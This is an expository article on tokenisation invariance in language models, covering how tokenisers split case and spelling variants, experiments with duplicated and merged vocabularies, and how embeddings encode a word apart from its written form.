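# Tokenisation-invariant behaviour in language models: why case and spelling variants of a word get similar internal treatment

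## How one word becomes different tokens, and what counts as similar treatment

A large language model estimates which piece of text comes next in a passage. A separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the passage into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed, numbered list. The model receives only each token's number, not its letters. A person reads "John", "JOHN" and "john" as the same name, but each reaches the model as a different number or sequence of numbers, and nothing in those numbers marks them as related.

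Tokenisation invariance is the degree to which a model's internal states and outputs stay the same when only the tokens for a word or text change. The evidence suggests that this invariance is partial. Models largely treat a word's written forms as the same word, but they also keep and use information about the form. The degree of invariance matters for explaining a model's behaviour one token at a time, and it is relevant to why fluent models make mistakes about spelling.

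### From text to tokens

Most current tokenisers use a vocabulary of subwords, pieces that range from single characters to whole words. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 entries built with byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rarer ones stay in pieces. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) gives the example of "Tokenization", which splits into two tokens, numbers 30,642 and 1,634. The tokeniser applies the same merges every time, so it always splits a given text in the same way, and this split is called the canonical tokenisation.

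Frequency drives this process, and GPT-2's tokeniser has no special rule for capital letters. It also attaches a space to the word that follows it. (Below, a space inside the quotation marks belongs to the text.) The blogger nostalgebraist, in *bpe blues*, pointed out that GPT-2's vocabulary therefore contains English "not once but in several copies", and that the copies do not even split in the same places. The word "farther" shows it:

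| Written form | Where it typically occurs | GPT-2 tokens (with their numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| " farther" | inside a sentence | " farther" (18485) |
| "farther" | lower case, no space before it | "f" (69), "art" (433), "her" (372) |
| " Farther" | start of a sentence within a paragraph | " F" (376), "art" (433), "her" (372) |
| "Farther" | start of a paragraph | "F" (37), "art" (433), "her" (372) |

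The everyday form in the first row has no token in common with the other three.

Names also get different tokens depending on position and case. In GPT-2's tokeniser, " Ralph" is one token, while "Ralph" at the start of a text is two, "R" and "alph". *Tokenizer decasing*, by stephantul, reports that the tokeniser of multilingual-e5-base, a model that turns texts into vectors for search, produces one token for "Amsterdam" but three for "amsterdam" ("am", "ster" and "dam"). Writing a word in all capitals tends to split it further. GPT-4's tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and "STRAWBERRY" into "ST", "RAW", "B" and "ERRY". An opening bracket can also merge with the first letters to form "(str". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists sixteen such spellings and contexts of "strawberry" and counts 22 distinct tokens among them.

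A common name like "John" can be written in lower case, with an initial capital or in all capitals, each with or without a space in front, which gives six forms. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, checked how many of the six have their own entry in cl100k, the vocabulary of GPT-4. Of the 10,000 most frequent English words, cl100k stores 3,784 as single tokens, in an average of 4.2 forms each, and 771 have all six. Such near-duplicate tokens take up a sizeable share of a typical vocabulary. Land and Meister also counted 5,178 other words that are a single token in only one of the two spacings and split into two or more tokens in the other.

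Tokenisers can be designed to avoid separate entries for case variants. An uncased tokeniser, such as the one for bert-base-uncased, first converts all text to lower case, so "Amsterdam" and "amsterdam" become the same token and the distinction is lost. Land and Meister tested a less drastic design, based partly on reverse-engineering the tokeniser of Anthropic's model Claude. It puts a separate code for title case or upper case before a lower-cased word, so that "ash", "Ash" and "ASH" can share one entry without any loss of information. Some duplicates still return with this design, because the vocabulary-learning step may merge a frequent word and its case code into a new token. Since some tokenisers already connect case variants in part, any claim that a model has learned to connect them depends on which tokeniser the model uses.

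### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process a sequence of tokens in a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this structure in a form that later work on model internals has widely adopted.

The model first uses each token's number to select a row from a large table. That row is the token's embedding, the learned vector with which the token enters the model. In GPT-2, "The" is number 464 and " the" is number 262, as the programmer Simon Willison noted, so the two select different rows. Training adjusts each row from the occurrences of its own token. If the two rows end up alike, training has made them so because the tokens occur in similar surroundings and call for similar predictions.

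From then on the model holds one vector at every token position. After a given layer this vector is the position's hidden state. Each layer contains two kinds of component, and both work by adding something to the vector already there:

- Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. For position i, a head computes a weighted sum rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a transformed copy of the vector at position j and the weights Aᵢⱼ add up to 1. These weights are the attention pattern. The head then transforms rᵢ once more and adds the result to position i.
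- The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each position's vector on its own, without looking at any other position.

After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with every entry in the vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, or logit, which the model converts into a probability.

Consider "Amsterdam" and "amsterdam" in a transformer that reads from left to right. The capitalised form is one token, and its embedding can already contain most of the model's information about the city. The lower-case form is three tokens, "am", "ster" and "dam". The model cannot identify the city at "am", because that token could also begin "amber" or be the verb. Attention heads can combine all three tokens only at "dam", where the model can form something like a representation of the whole word, a process called detokenisation. Researchers therefore usually have to compare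 the capitalised form's single position with the lower-case form's last position, after some layers of processing.

The additive design also lets a model represent the word that variants share without losing how each one was written, at least in principle. Hidden states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues stress that information, once added, persists in its own part of that space unless a later layer actively removes it. A vector can thus hold "this is the name John" in some directions and "in capitals" in others.

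### The kinds of variant

The word "variant" covers changes that differ a good deal in what they leave intact.

| Kind | Example | Do the characters change? | Can the meaning change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retokenisation (same text, other valid tokens) | "sche" + "mat" + "ics" or "schema" + "tics" | No | No |
| Leading space | "Example", " Example" | Only the space | Rarely, but it marks position in the text |
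| Letter case | "john", "JOHN"; "polish", "Polish" | Yes | Yes, for some words |
| Regional spelling | "colour", "color" | Yes | Rarely, but it is a clue to the writer |
| Misspelling | "dictionary", "dicionary" | Yes | Not the intended meaning, though a slip can produce another real word |
| Script | "Beograd", "Београд" | Yes, nearly all | Rarely, though a transliteration can be ambiguous |

Retokenisation is the cleanest case because the text stays identical. It rarely happens in ordinary use because the tokeniser always produces its canonical split, so researchers have to bypass the tokeniser to get a different one. The remaining kinds are surface variants, which are other written forms of the same word and are common in ordinary text.

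Case is the riskiest of these differences to ignore, because it can change a word's meaning. "Polish" is a nationality, but "polish" is a verb meaning to shine, and "US" is a country, but "us" is a pronoun. A model that treated both words in such a pair identically would be wrong. "John" and "JOHN" name the same person, but the capitals may signal a heading, an official form or shouting. Spacing usually matters less, though it can also carry information. *bpe blues* observes that in GPT-2 a capitalised word without a space before it mostly comes right after a line break, so the token also indicates that a paragraph has just begun.

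Whether a model should treat regional spellings alike depends largely on the task. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) separates tasks in which a model should be robust to such variation from tasks in which it should be sensitive to it. British or American spelling does not affect whether one sentence follows from another, but it may well help to show whether two texts have the same author. Some cases fall awkwardly in between. For example, British writers distinguish a "metre" of cloth from a gas "meter", while Americans write "meter" for both.

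Misspellings add most to the number of forms. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, report that GPT's tokeniser splits "dictionary", without a leading space, into "d" + "ictionary", and "dicionary" into "d" + "icion" + "ary". They estimate that one long word of this sort, counting inflected forms and misspellings, appears as over 200 different token sequences on average in a sixth of the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Many pairs of these sequences share no token. They suggest that this variety makes it useful for a model to learn how tokens are spelt, because spelling is one general way to connect all the sequences, including ones that were not in its training data.

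Changing the letters of a word usually also changes how it is split into tokens, which complicates experiments on surface variants. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) demonstrates this with the tokeniser of Google's Gemma-2. The sentence "This is a string, or is it?" takes nine tokens. With scrambled capitals it takes thirteen, and only four of the original tokens remain. If a model then behaves differently, the cause may be the unusual capitals, the larger number of tokens or their rarity. Retokenising the same text isolates the effect of the split, but nothing isolates the effect of the capitals quite as neatly.

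### A definition

For retokenisation, *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) defines the valid tokenisations of a text x as all sequences of vocabulary tokens that decode to exactly x. "John" has three gaps between its letters, and each can be cut or left uncut, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to divide it, from the whole word to "J" + "o" + "h" + "n". Only divisions whose pieces are all in the vocabulary are valid. A text of n characters has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ valid tokenisations, so even a single sentence can have an enormous number of them, of which exactly one is canonical.

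Now let f stand for the model, as a function from a token sequence to some result. The model is tokenisation-invariant if

f(t₁) ≈ f(t₂)

for any two tokenisations t₁ and t₂ of the same x. Ghosh and Jyothi measure the departure from this ideal as a distance, d(f(t₁), f(t₂)), which is zero when the two results are the same. They leave open what f returns: it may be an internal vector, the logits or an answer to a task. That flexibility is useful, but it also means that two researchers can both report "invariance" and have measured quite different things.

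The definition extends to surface variants by comparing f(T(x)) with f(T(x′)), where x and x′ are two written forms of a word, such as "John" and "JOHN", and T(x) and T(x′) are their canonical tokenisations. Any difference under retokenisation is a defect because the text itself is unchanged. Some difference between surface variants is appropriate, and how much depends on the word and the task. For example, a model asked who John is should give the same answer for both forms, but a model asked to copy the name exactly as written should preserve the difference in case.

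Using ≈ also requires a baseline, which is the similarity between unrelated words in the same model. A similarity of 0.7 between the vectors of "John" and "JOHN" would be good evidence of similar treatment if unrelated words scored 0.1, but not if they also scored 0.7.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The model treats John and JOHN alike" can mean that their internal vectors are close, that one can read the same word from both vectors, or that the model's outputs agree. Any of these can be true when another is false.

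The same information can be read out of two vectors even if they are not close together. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's vectors. Kaushal and Mahowald trained probes to tell from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter. On GPT-J, an open model from 2021, the probes reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 93.7, against 48.4 for probes on random vectors. Words that contain a "w" have little else in common, and their embeddings need not be near one another for a probe to detect the letter. Similarly, a model might represent "John" and "JOHN" by rather distant vectors, and a suitable probe could still identify the name from either one. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe finds.

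Close vectors do not guarantee matching outputs. If the vectors for "Polish" and "polish" differ along only a few directions, but later layers rely on those directions, the small difference between the vectors produces a large difference in the model's predictions.

Similar outputs are weak evidence of similar internal treatment. A multiple-choice question has perhaps four possible answers, so very different internal states can lead to the same one. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) changed only the letter case in their prompts. In text, attention moved towards words in contrasting case in every model they tested that does not reason at length before answering. Accuracy showed no matching trend, sometimes rising and sometimes falling. Accuracy scores alone could therefore hide a clear internal change, and anyone relying only on attention weights would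 overestimate the effect of case on answers.

Outputs can also differ in the strictest case, where the text is identical and only the tokens change. When Ghosh and Jyothi randomly split prompts into other valid tokens, the average score of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct across 27 languages fell by 23.8% in relative terms. The drop was smaller in English than in most of the other languages. A result for one language, model and task therefore does not justify a general claim about invariance.

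### What each kind of evidence can establish

- Training experiments add duplicate tokens to a vocabulary, or remove them, and compare the models that result. They are the most direct way to find out how the similarity arises and what duplication costs. Most use small models, because training is expensive.
- Comparisons of internal vectors test closeness, and probes test whether the word is readable. Neither establishes that the model relies on what the researcher found.
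- Attention patterns show where a head reads from. They do not show what it copies, which in a transformer is a separate matter, as Elhage and colleagues explain, or whether the answer depends on it.
- Inputs that differ only in case keep the wording fixed and reveal the effect of a realistic change on the whole model. The effect of the letters and that of the new token boundaries usually arrive together.
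- Interventions come closest to showing a mechanism. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an internal vector in one run with the vector from another run and observes what happens to the output. If the vector from "JOHN" can stand in for the one from "John" and the answer survives, the two are interchangeable for that purpose, on the prompts in the test.
- Behavioural tests measure agreement in the outputs directly, and researchers can run them on models whose insides they cannot inspect. A high score leaves open whether the model formed the same representation of the word both times or reached the right answer by two different routes.

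## Training experiments with duplicated and merged vocabularies

At the start of training, the embeddings of "now" and "Now" are unrelated lists of random numbers. Any similarity they have at the end comes from training, and experiments that alter the vocabulary can show how it arises.

Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, gave every token in a vocabulary an artificial duplicate. In a second set of experiments, they merged natural near duplicates such as "now" and "Now". This was the first controlled study of the question. Most of its models have about 100 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is very small by current standards.

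The study also measured the percentage by which a vocabulary would shrink if tokens that differ only in spacing, capitalisation or a plural "s" counted as one. This near-duplicate rate was 35% for Meta's Llama 1 and 2, 43% for GPT-4 and 46% for Claude 2.1, with Mistral's and Google's open models in between. Case alone accounted for 20% to 32%, depending on the tokeniser.

### Why training pulls variants together

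During training, the model predicts each next token in a passage. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the vectors and weights used in each prediction to make the actual next token more probable. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) point out in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* that a token missing from the current batch of text gets no update to its row in the input embedding table.

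If two tokens occur in similar passages and are followed by similar words, a change that improves predictions after one would, on average, also improve predictions after the other. Their embedding rows start far apart, but training updates move them towards the same region, and after enough updates little of the random starting point remains. This process requires no information about spelling. "Sofa" and "couch" should move together for the same reason, so closeness alone does not show that a model encodes two tokens as forms of one word.

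Each token also has an output embedding, which the model compares with its final hidden state to score the token as a possible next token. When the next token is "Now", training moves its output embedding towards the hidden state at that point. If similar hidden states come before "now", the output embeddings of "Now" and "now" also move closer together.

Schäfer and colleagues offer the shared-context explanation cautiously, and they did not measure the updates directly. If shared contexts are enough to bring duplicates together, a much simpler model should do the same. To test this, they trained word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from the neighbouring words, on the same duplicated text. Its duplicates aligned even more strongly than the transformer's, so the effect doesn't depend on attention or on a stack of layers.

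### Giving every token a twin

Real variants always differ a little in use, so Schäfer and colleagues created artificial equivalent tokens to test how well a model generalises between them. They duplicated each entry in a 16,000-entry byte-pair vocabulary, which gave 32,000 entries. They then replaced each token in the training text with one of its two copies, chosen by an independent coin flip. The model receives no sign that the copies belong together.

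The main model was a 12-layer transformer in the style of GPT-2. It trained on about 1.2 billion tokens of English books, which takes six hours on a single consumer graphics card.

This model's perplexity, the usual score for language models, can't be compared directly with an ordinary model's. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal, where surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A perplexity of 22 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 22 equally likely tokens. The model with duplicates also has to predict the coin flip, which is unpredictable. Even a perfect model would therefore give each actual token half the probability, and its perplexity would double for a reason unrelated to language.

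Projected perplexity removes this handicap by adding up the probabilities of equivalent tokens before scoring. Let S be the function that maps each token w to the entry c that its variants share. The model's projected probability for c is

p_S(c | context) = Σ p(w | context), summed over all w with S(w) = c.

If the model gives a probability of 0.3 to each copy of "now", it gets the same score as if it had given 0.6 to a single "now". The projected perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p_S. With perfect duplicates, an ideal model would get the same score with either vocabulary, so any gap between two real models measures a failure to generalise from one copy to the other.

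| Model | Projected perplexity, small model | Projected perplexity, medium model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vocabulary, all the data | 21.9 | 16.3 |
| Ordinary vocabulary, 85% of the data | 22.6 | 16.7 |
| Ordinary vocabulary, 50% of the data | 25.3 | not tested |
| Every token duplicated, all the data | 22.7 | 16.7 |

Each copy appears half as often as the original token did. If the model had learned about each copy separately, we would expect it to perform roughly like an ordinary model trained on half the data. Instead, it did about as well as one trained on 85% of the data, so what it learned from one copy mostly, but not fully, transferred to the other. Duplication therefore raised the amount of data needed for a given score by roughly 17%. The 85% figure stayed fairly steady when Schäfer and colleagues varied the amount of data up to threefold, and the medium model, with 370 million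 parameters and 2.8 billion training tokens, showed a similar gap.

Real vocabularies contain fewer duplicates than this. The loss in data efficiency grew roughly in line with the proportion of entries that were duplicated. Duplicating 70% of the original entries lowered data efficiency by about 10%. About 41% of the resulting vocabulary was redundant, which is close to the rates in commercial tokenisers. Schäfer and colleagues treat the 10% as an upper bound on what a model could gain from generalising perfectly across its near-duplicates, because natural pairs are less alike than artificial ones.

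The model's embeddings help to explain both the transfer and the loss. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular vectors. The two copies of a token had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, and frequent tokens scored higher than rare ones. When Schäfer and colleagues made one copy less likely than the other, the similarity depended mainly on how often the rarer copy occurred. This fits the shared-context explanation, since a vector that has received few updates is still close to its random start. Real variants rarely occur equally often. "NOW" is much less common than "now", and the evidence from twins suggests that its vector will be the less trained of the two.

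To see where duplication hurts performance, the same researchers duplicated only half of the vocabulary and used the other half as a control. Compared with the ordinary model, surprisal rose by 0.018 on duplicated tokens and by 0.012 on the others. Duplicating outputs would not hurt a model that simply counts which tokens follow which, because the counts for the two copies add up to the original count. But a neural network has to learn an output embedding for each copy from half as many examples, and predictions worsened most for rare tokens. Predictions also got worse when more of the last 16 tokens were duplicates, though the researchers found no clear trend across the model's whole context window.

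Schäfer and colleagues also tested whether a skill learned on one copy carries over to the other. They fine-tuned the duplicated model (trained it further) using only the first copy of each token. The training tasks came from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The embeddings stayed frozen, so the copies could not move closer together or further apart. The researchers then tested the model on text made entirely of second copies. Average accuracy was 0.71 with either copy, compared with 0.72 for the ordinary model.

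A cosine similarity of 0.8 was therefore enough for the skill to carry over fully, as measured by accuracy. Fine-tuning changed only the layers above the embeddings, and those changes worked equally well for both copies, so these layers must rely largely on something the two copies share.

### Merging natural pairs

If real near-duplicates were interchangeable, merging them should make training a little more efficient. Schäfer and colleagues tested this by applying four mappings to their ordinary 16,000-entry vocabulary. The first ignored spaces, so " the" became "the". The second ignored capitals, so "Now" became "now". The third removed plural endings, and the fourth combined all three, so " Books" became "book". Each merged model had one embedding per group and no information about which form had appeared in the text.

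The experiment with twins predicted that the combined mapping would lower perplexity by roughly 0.2, but it raised perplexity by more than one point. The other mappings also raised it.

| What the merge ignores | Share of vocabulary merged | Ordinary model | Merged model | Merged model with a marker vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | about 10% | 21.80 | 22.14 | 21.92 |
| Case | about 12% | 21.50 | 21.87 | 21.45 |
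| Plural | about 8% | 21.56 | 21.82 | 21.59 |
| All three | about 29% | 20.99 | 22.08 | 21.15 |

The figures are projected perplexities averaged over four runs, and lower is better. They are comparable only within a row, because each mapping groups different tokens together. Merging space, case or plural variants separately hurt performance as much as removing between 5% and 10% of the training data. Merging everything hurt it more, giving a perplexity of 22.08, compared with 21.76 for an ordinary model trained on 90% of the data.

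A word's written form helps to predict the words after it. Suppose "polish" and "Polish" are equally common, "polish" is always followed by "remover", and "Polish" is always followed by "government". A reader who can see whether the word is capitalised knows the next word. Lower-casing the text leaves two equally likely next words, which is one bit of uncertainty. That bit is the mutual information between the form and the next word, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In real text the amount is usually much smaller, because earlier words often show which meaning the writer intended.

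Schäfer and colleagues prove the general relation:

H_S(W) = H(C) − MI

H(C) is a perfect model's remaining uncertainty when predicting merged text. H_S(W) is its uncertainty about the same merged words when the preceding text keeps every original form. MI is the information about the next word that those original forms add to the merged text. In the experiment with twins, each form was chosen by coin flip, so MI was zero and merging would do no harm. For real capitals, spaces and plurals, MI is above zero, and even a perfect model does worse on merged text. A smaller vocabulary may help a real model learn faster, but in these experiments the lost information outweighed any such benefit.

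In the ordinary model's embeddings, natural pairs of all three kinds had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4, half the value for artificial twins. Schäfer and colleagues infer that the model distinguishes the two forms by meaning. That is probably part of the explanation, and the damage from merging shows that at least some of the differences are useful. But one member of a natural pair is usually much rarer than the other, and in the experiment with twins, rarity alone lowered similarity. The average therefore does not show how much of the difference comes from use and how much from too little training on the rarer form.

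Many of the pairs that differ only by a leading space are not forms of the same word. The researchers inspected 100 random pairs and found that 53 had very similar meanings, such as " writing" and the second part of "handwriting". About half of the rest had clearly different meanings, like the pronoun " he" and the "he" in "breathe". Most of the others were fragments too short to interpret. Pairs that differ in case were generally much closer in meaning. The low similarity of space pairs is therefore weaker evidence about how a model treats variants of a name like "John".

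The last column of the table gives results for models in which Schäfer and colleagues tried to restore the lost information by adding a single learned vector to the input wherever merging had changed a token. In the model that ignored case, "Now" was represented by the embedding of "now" plus this vector, and the same vector was added for every other capitalised word. The combined model had three such vectors, one for each kind of change. This recovered most of the lost performance. The models that merged only space, case or plural variants no longer differed significantly from the ordinary model, though the combined model remained slightly but significantly worse.

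So a model can represent a capitalised word reasonably well as the word itself plus a general "capitalised" signal, which is what partial invariance would look like inside the embeddings. However, no merged model clearly beat the ordinary one. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that pairs differ in too many ways for one vector to capture. For example, capitalising "now" has a very different effect from capitalising "polish". The vector also restored information only to the input. At the output, merged forms still shared one embedding, even where they occur after different kinds of text, and in a separate test the models predicted merged tokens slightly worse.

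### Sharing the word and keeping its form

Tokenisers can make the same separation between a word and its form. Land and Meister ran the closest later training test of this idea, using the boundary markers and case codes described earlier. They trained models with 298 million parameters and measured bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to predict each byte of the original text. This measure includes the bits needed to predict capitals and spaces, so a scheme cannot improve its score by discarding them.

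In English and Russian, every marker scheme tested in training beat the ordinary vocabulary. The improvements were small, between about 0.4% and 1.7%, but statistically significant. Adding case codes to the fullest set of boundary markers lowered bits per byte a little further in both languages. In Russian with byte-pair encoding, for instance, the advantage over the ordinary vocabulary grew from 0.0068 to 0.0081.

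These results need not conflict with the failed merges, because the interventions differ in important ways. Schäfer and colleagues split the text into tokens first and merged tokens afterwards, so a word that was one token in one form and several in another stayed that way. Land and Meister changed the text before learning the vocabulary, so word forms that had been split quite differently could share the same pieces, which freed vocabulary entries for other strings. Land and Meister also kept all the information about the original form.

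The improvement may not come only from removing duplication, because the markers also show the model where each word begins and ends. Land and Meister acknowledge that they could not fully separate the two effects. Korean had the highest rate of space duplication of the six languages they examined, with 38.8% of vocabulary entries having a partner that differed only by a leading space, compared with 25.3% in English. If duplication were the main problem, Korean should have gained most from removing it, but no marker scheme improved the average Korean result. Why Korean differs is still an open question.

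*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic model that uses a similar device, a special "Caps Lock" token. One prompt contains the name of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by an opening bracket and the letter "N". The model completes the acronym NDAG, and because the Caps Lock token marks the capitals separately, it has to predict the token "dag". In such a model, "dag" and "DAG" share a token from the beginning, so training does not have to bring two separate embeddings together.

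### What carries over to large models

The shared-context mechanism should apply to models of any size, since large models also start from random embeddings and update them token by token. Evidence from larger models is consistent with this. Papadimitriou and Prince tracked the embeddings of two open models, Pythia with 12 billion parameters and OLMo with 7 billion, across hundreds of training checkpoints. Frequent words reached their final arrangement first, while rare words kept some trace of their random starting values. The words that changed most during the last 85% of training were typically rare, often technical, and moved closer to their own inflected forms. The artificial twins showed the same dependence on frequency in a model about a hundred times smaller. Papadimitriou and Prince did not test case variants separately.

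A shared "capitalised" vector also works fairly well in models of seven to nine billion parameters. In *Vocab Diet*, Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025) took already trained models and calculated the average difference between the embeddings of capitalised words and their lower-case forms. They then replaced each capitalised word's embedding with that of its lower-case form plus this average difference. To test the new vector, they inserted it into a short prompt that leads the model to write out the word the vector represents. Llama-3-8B produced the intended capitalised word in 80% of about 6,000 cases, and in 89% after the model's early layers had processed the vector. The method even worked for most capitalised words that have no token of their own, and so had no single embedding during training.

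Reif and colleagues then removed about 10,000 tokens for capitalised and inflected forms from Llama-3-8B and built those forms from shared parts instead. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only the added vectors. The average score over nine benchmarks fell from 62.9 to 62.1, but the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions that requires an exact answer, fell by 8.3 points. The larger drop suggests that choosing the right written form for the output remained difficult. The experiment was also selective, because any word that failed the earlier check kept its original tokens. In the published version, Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2026) also extended the method to pretraining and freed 10% to 40% of vocabulary entries, with little effect on benchmark results.

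The numbers from small models are much less likely to apply to large ones. Trillions of training tokens include many occurrences of even an uncommon form, which should bring more pairs into alignment and reduce the 17% extra training data that duplication requires. Schäfer and colleagues saw no clear sign of this decline, but they tested only a threefold range of model and data size, and only in English. Large models also tend to have larger vocabularies, which include more rare forms, each with fewer occurrences.

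Vocabulary size may also change how a model represents variants. Reif and colleagues compared models with different vocabularies and found that those with 8,000 to 10,000 English word tokens, such as Llama 2, tended to represent word forms through consistent differences between vectors. Models with about 40,000 such tokens, such as Gemma 2, relied more on a separate vector for each form. The single marker vector that worked well with a 16,000-entry vocabulary might therefore do worse in a model with ten times as many entries, even if that model has learned that the forms are related.

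## Comparing the internal vectors of variants

In the training experiments, the embeddings of artificial twins had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and those of natural pairs such as "now" and "Now" about 0.4. Neither number is very informative by itself, because 0.4 could come from two vectors that encode the word identically and differ only in how they encode case, or from two that overlap partly in everything they encode. Researchers distinguish such cases by measuring the angle between the vectors, the direction of the difference between them, or the number of sparse autoencoder features they share.

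### Four vectors for two names

The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

where a·b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and |a| is the length of a. To see what the measure picks up, imagine a model with only three dimensions, one for being the name John, one for being the name Mary and one for upper case:

| Written form | John-identity | Mary-identity | Upper case |
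|---|---|---|---|
| John | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| JOHN | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mary | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| MARY | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For John and JOHN, a·b is 1 and the lengths are 1 and √2, so the cosine is about 0.71. JOHN and MARY have a cosine of 0.5, only because both are in capitals. John and Mary have a cosine of 0.

In this model the name's identity is invariant to case, even though the cosine is only 0.71. The first coordinate is 1 for both forms of John and 0 for both forms of Mary, so a later component that reads only that coordinate would respond identically to John and JOHN. Another component could detect case from the third coordinate. Subtracting John from JOHN, or Mary from MARY, gives (0, 0, 1), so the direction for case does not depend on the name.

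If the model marks capitals twice as strongly, with a 2 in the last column, the cosine of John and JOHN falls to 0.45 and that of JOHN and MARY rises to 0.8. JOHN is then closer to MARY than to John, yet the first coordinate still identifies the name without error. A single cosine can't separate how much identity two vectors share from how strongly the model marks the written form.

*UniCase* (2020) describes a model designed to represent a word separately from its case. Its input embedding is the sum of three vectors, one each for the lower-case word, its case and its position in the text. The model also predicts the word and its case as separate tasks, with errors on case weighted one tenth as much as errors on the word. Ordinary language models aren't designed this way, so any similar structure in them has to come from training.

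### The baseline of unrelated words

Suppose every vector in the toy model also has a fourth coordinate, always equal to 2. The cosine between John and JOHN is then 0.91, and the cosine between John and Mary is 0.8. Both scores are high mostly because of the fourth coordinate, which is the same for every word and so carries no information about any of them.

The average cosine between random words differs a good deal from model to model. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) compared all pairs among about 80,000 English words and found a higher average in the embeddings from OpenELM, Ada and LLaMA than in those from PaLM or older methods. Most of the 11 models also separated words with related meanings from unrelated ones poorly.

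Random words are also an easy baseline to beat. *Enhancing Lexicon-Based Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2025) clustered a language model's tokens and grouped "review" with "Review", but also "rapid" with "quickly" and "cannot" with "impossible". If a vector for "John" were closer to "JOHN" than to "table", that would show only that it captures something about names. Comparing it with "George" is a better test of whether it captures this particular name.

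### Case as a direction

If real models resemble the toy model, subtracting a lower-case word's vector from that of its capitalised form should give roughly the same result for every word. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tested this on the output embeddings of the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-2. Their "lower ⇒ upper" set, one of 27, has 34 pairs such as "always" and "Always". Others cover plurals, verb forms, male and female words, and translations.

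The procedure was as follows:

1. Subtract the lower-case vector from the capitalised one in each pair.
2. Leave out one pair and average the differences of the others, which gives an estimate of the case direction.
3. Measure how far the difference for the omitted pair extends along that direction.
4. Do the same for the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words, as a baseline.

The case pairs aligned with their common direction much more closely than random pairs did. The same was true of every other set except the one that paired things with their parts, such as "bus" and "seats".

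A shared direction has a definite meaning for the model's predictions. If h is the final hidden state and u(w) is the output embedding of token w, the probability of w is proportional to exp(h·u(w)). It follows that

log [P("Always") / P("always")] = h·(u("Always") − u("always")).

When the difference on the right points in the same direction for every word, the component of h along that direction determines the preference for capitalised variants across the whole vocabulary. The choice of word can then depend on other components of h.

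Park and colleagues did not use the ordinary cosine, because training does not determine it. One can stretch all output embeddings along some direction and shrink the hidden states to match, and every predicted probability stays the same. In the toy model, doubling the upper-case coordinate lowered the cosine of John and JOHN from 0.71 to 0.45. If the hidden states compared with those vectors had half as much in that coordinate, the model's behaviour would not change at all. Park and colleagues therefore replaced the dot product with

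⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ b,

where Cov(u) is the covariance matrix of the output embeddings. They chose this form so that concepts which can vary independently, such as gender and language, come out perpendicular. The ordinary dot product worked fairly well for Llama-2 but failed to capture these relations in Google's Gemma-2B. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) draws a more general conclusion: claims about linear directions form a family, and its members differ in which representations they treat as the same.

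Under this measure the case direction was nearly perpendicular to most of the others, but it overlapped with the directions for translating between languages, except French to Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that this exception arises because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules, whereas German capitalises all nouns and English only proper ones. So case isn't as cleanly separate in Llama-2 as in the toy model. Near-perpendicularity is also weak evidence of separation, since two random directions in Llama-2's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* criticises this line of work, arguing that the perpendicular structure reported among categories appears practically everywhere, including where it should not.

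A stronger test is to change the hidden state and see what the model predicts. Park and colleagues did this and found that they could change the case of the model's output without changing the word. They took 15 sentence openings that lead to "king", such as "Long live the", and added increasing amounts of the case direction to the final hidden state. The odds of "King" against "king" rose, while the odds of "queen" against "king" stayed about the same. Adding the male-to-female direction instead raised the odds of "queen" against "king" and left the odds of "King" against "king" about the same.

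Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) point out a weakness in this test in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, which is that the odds between two tokens can stay constant while both lose probability to other tokens. In their newer experiments on Gemma-3-4B, simply adding a direction often shifted probability to unrelated tokens such as "to". Those experiments covered verb forms and translation into French, so they did not measure the size of this effect for the case direction.

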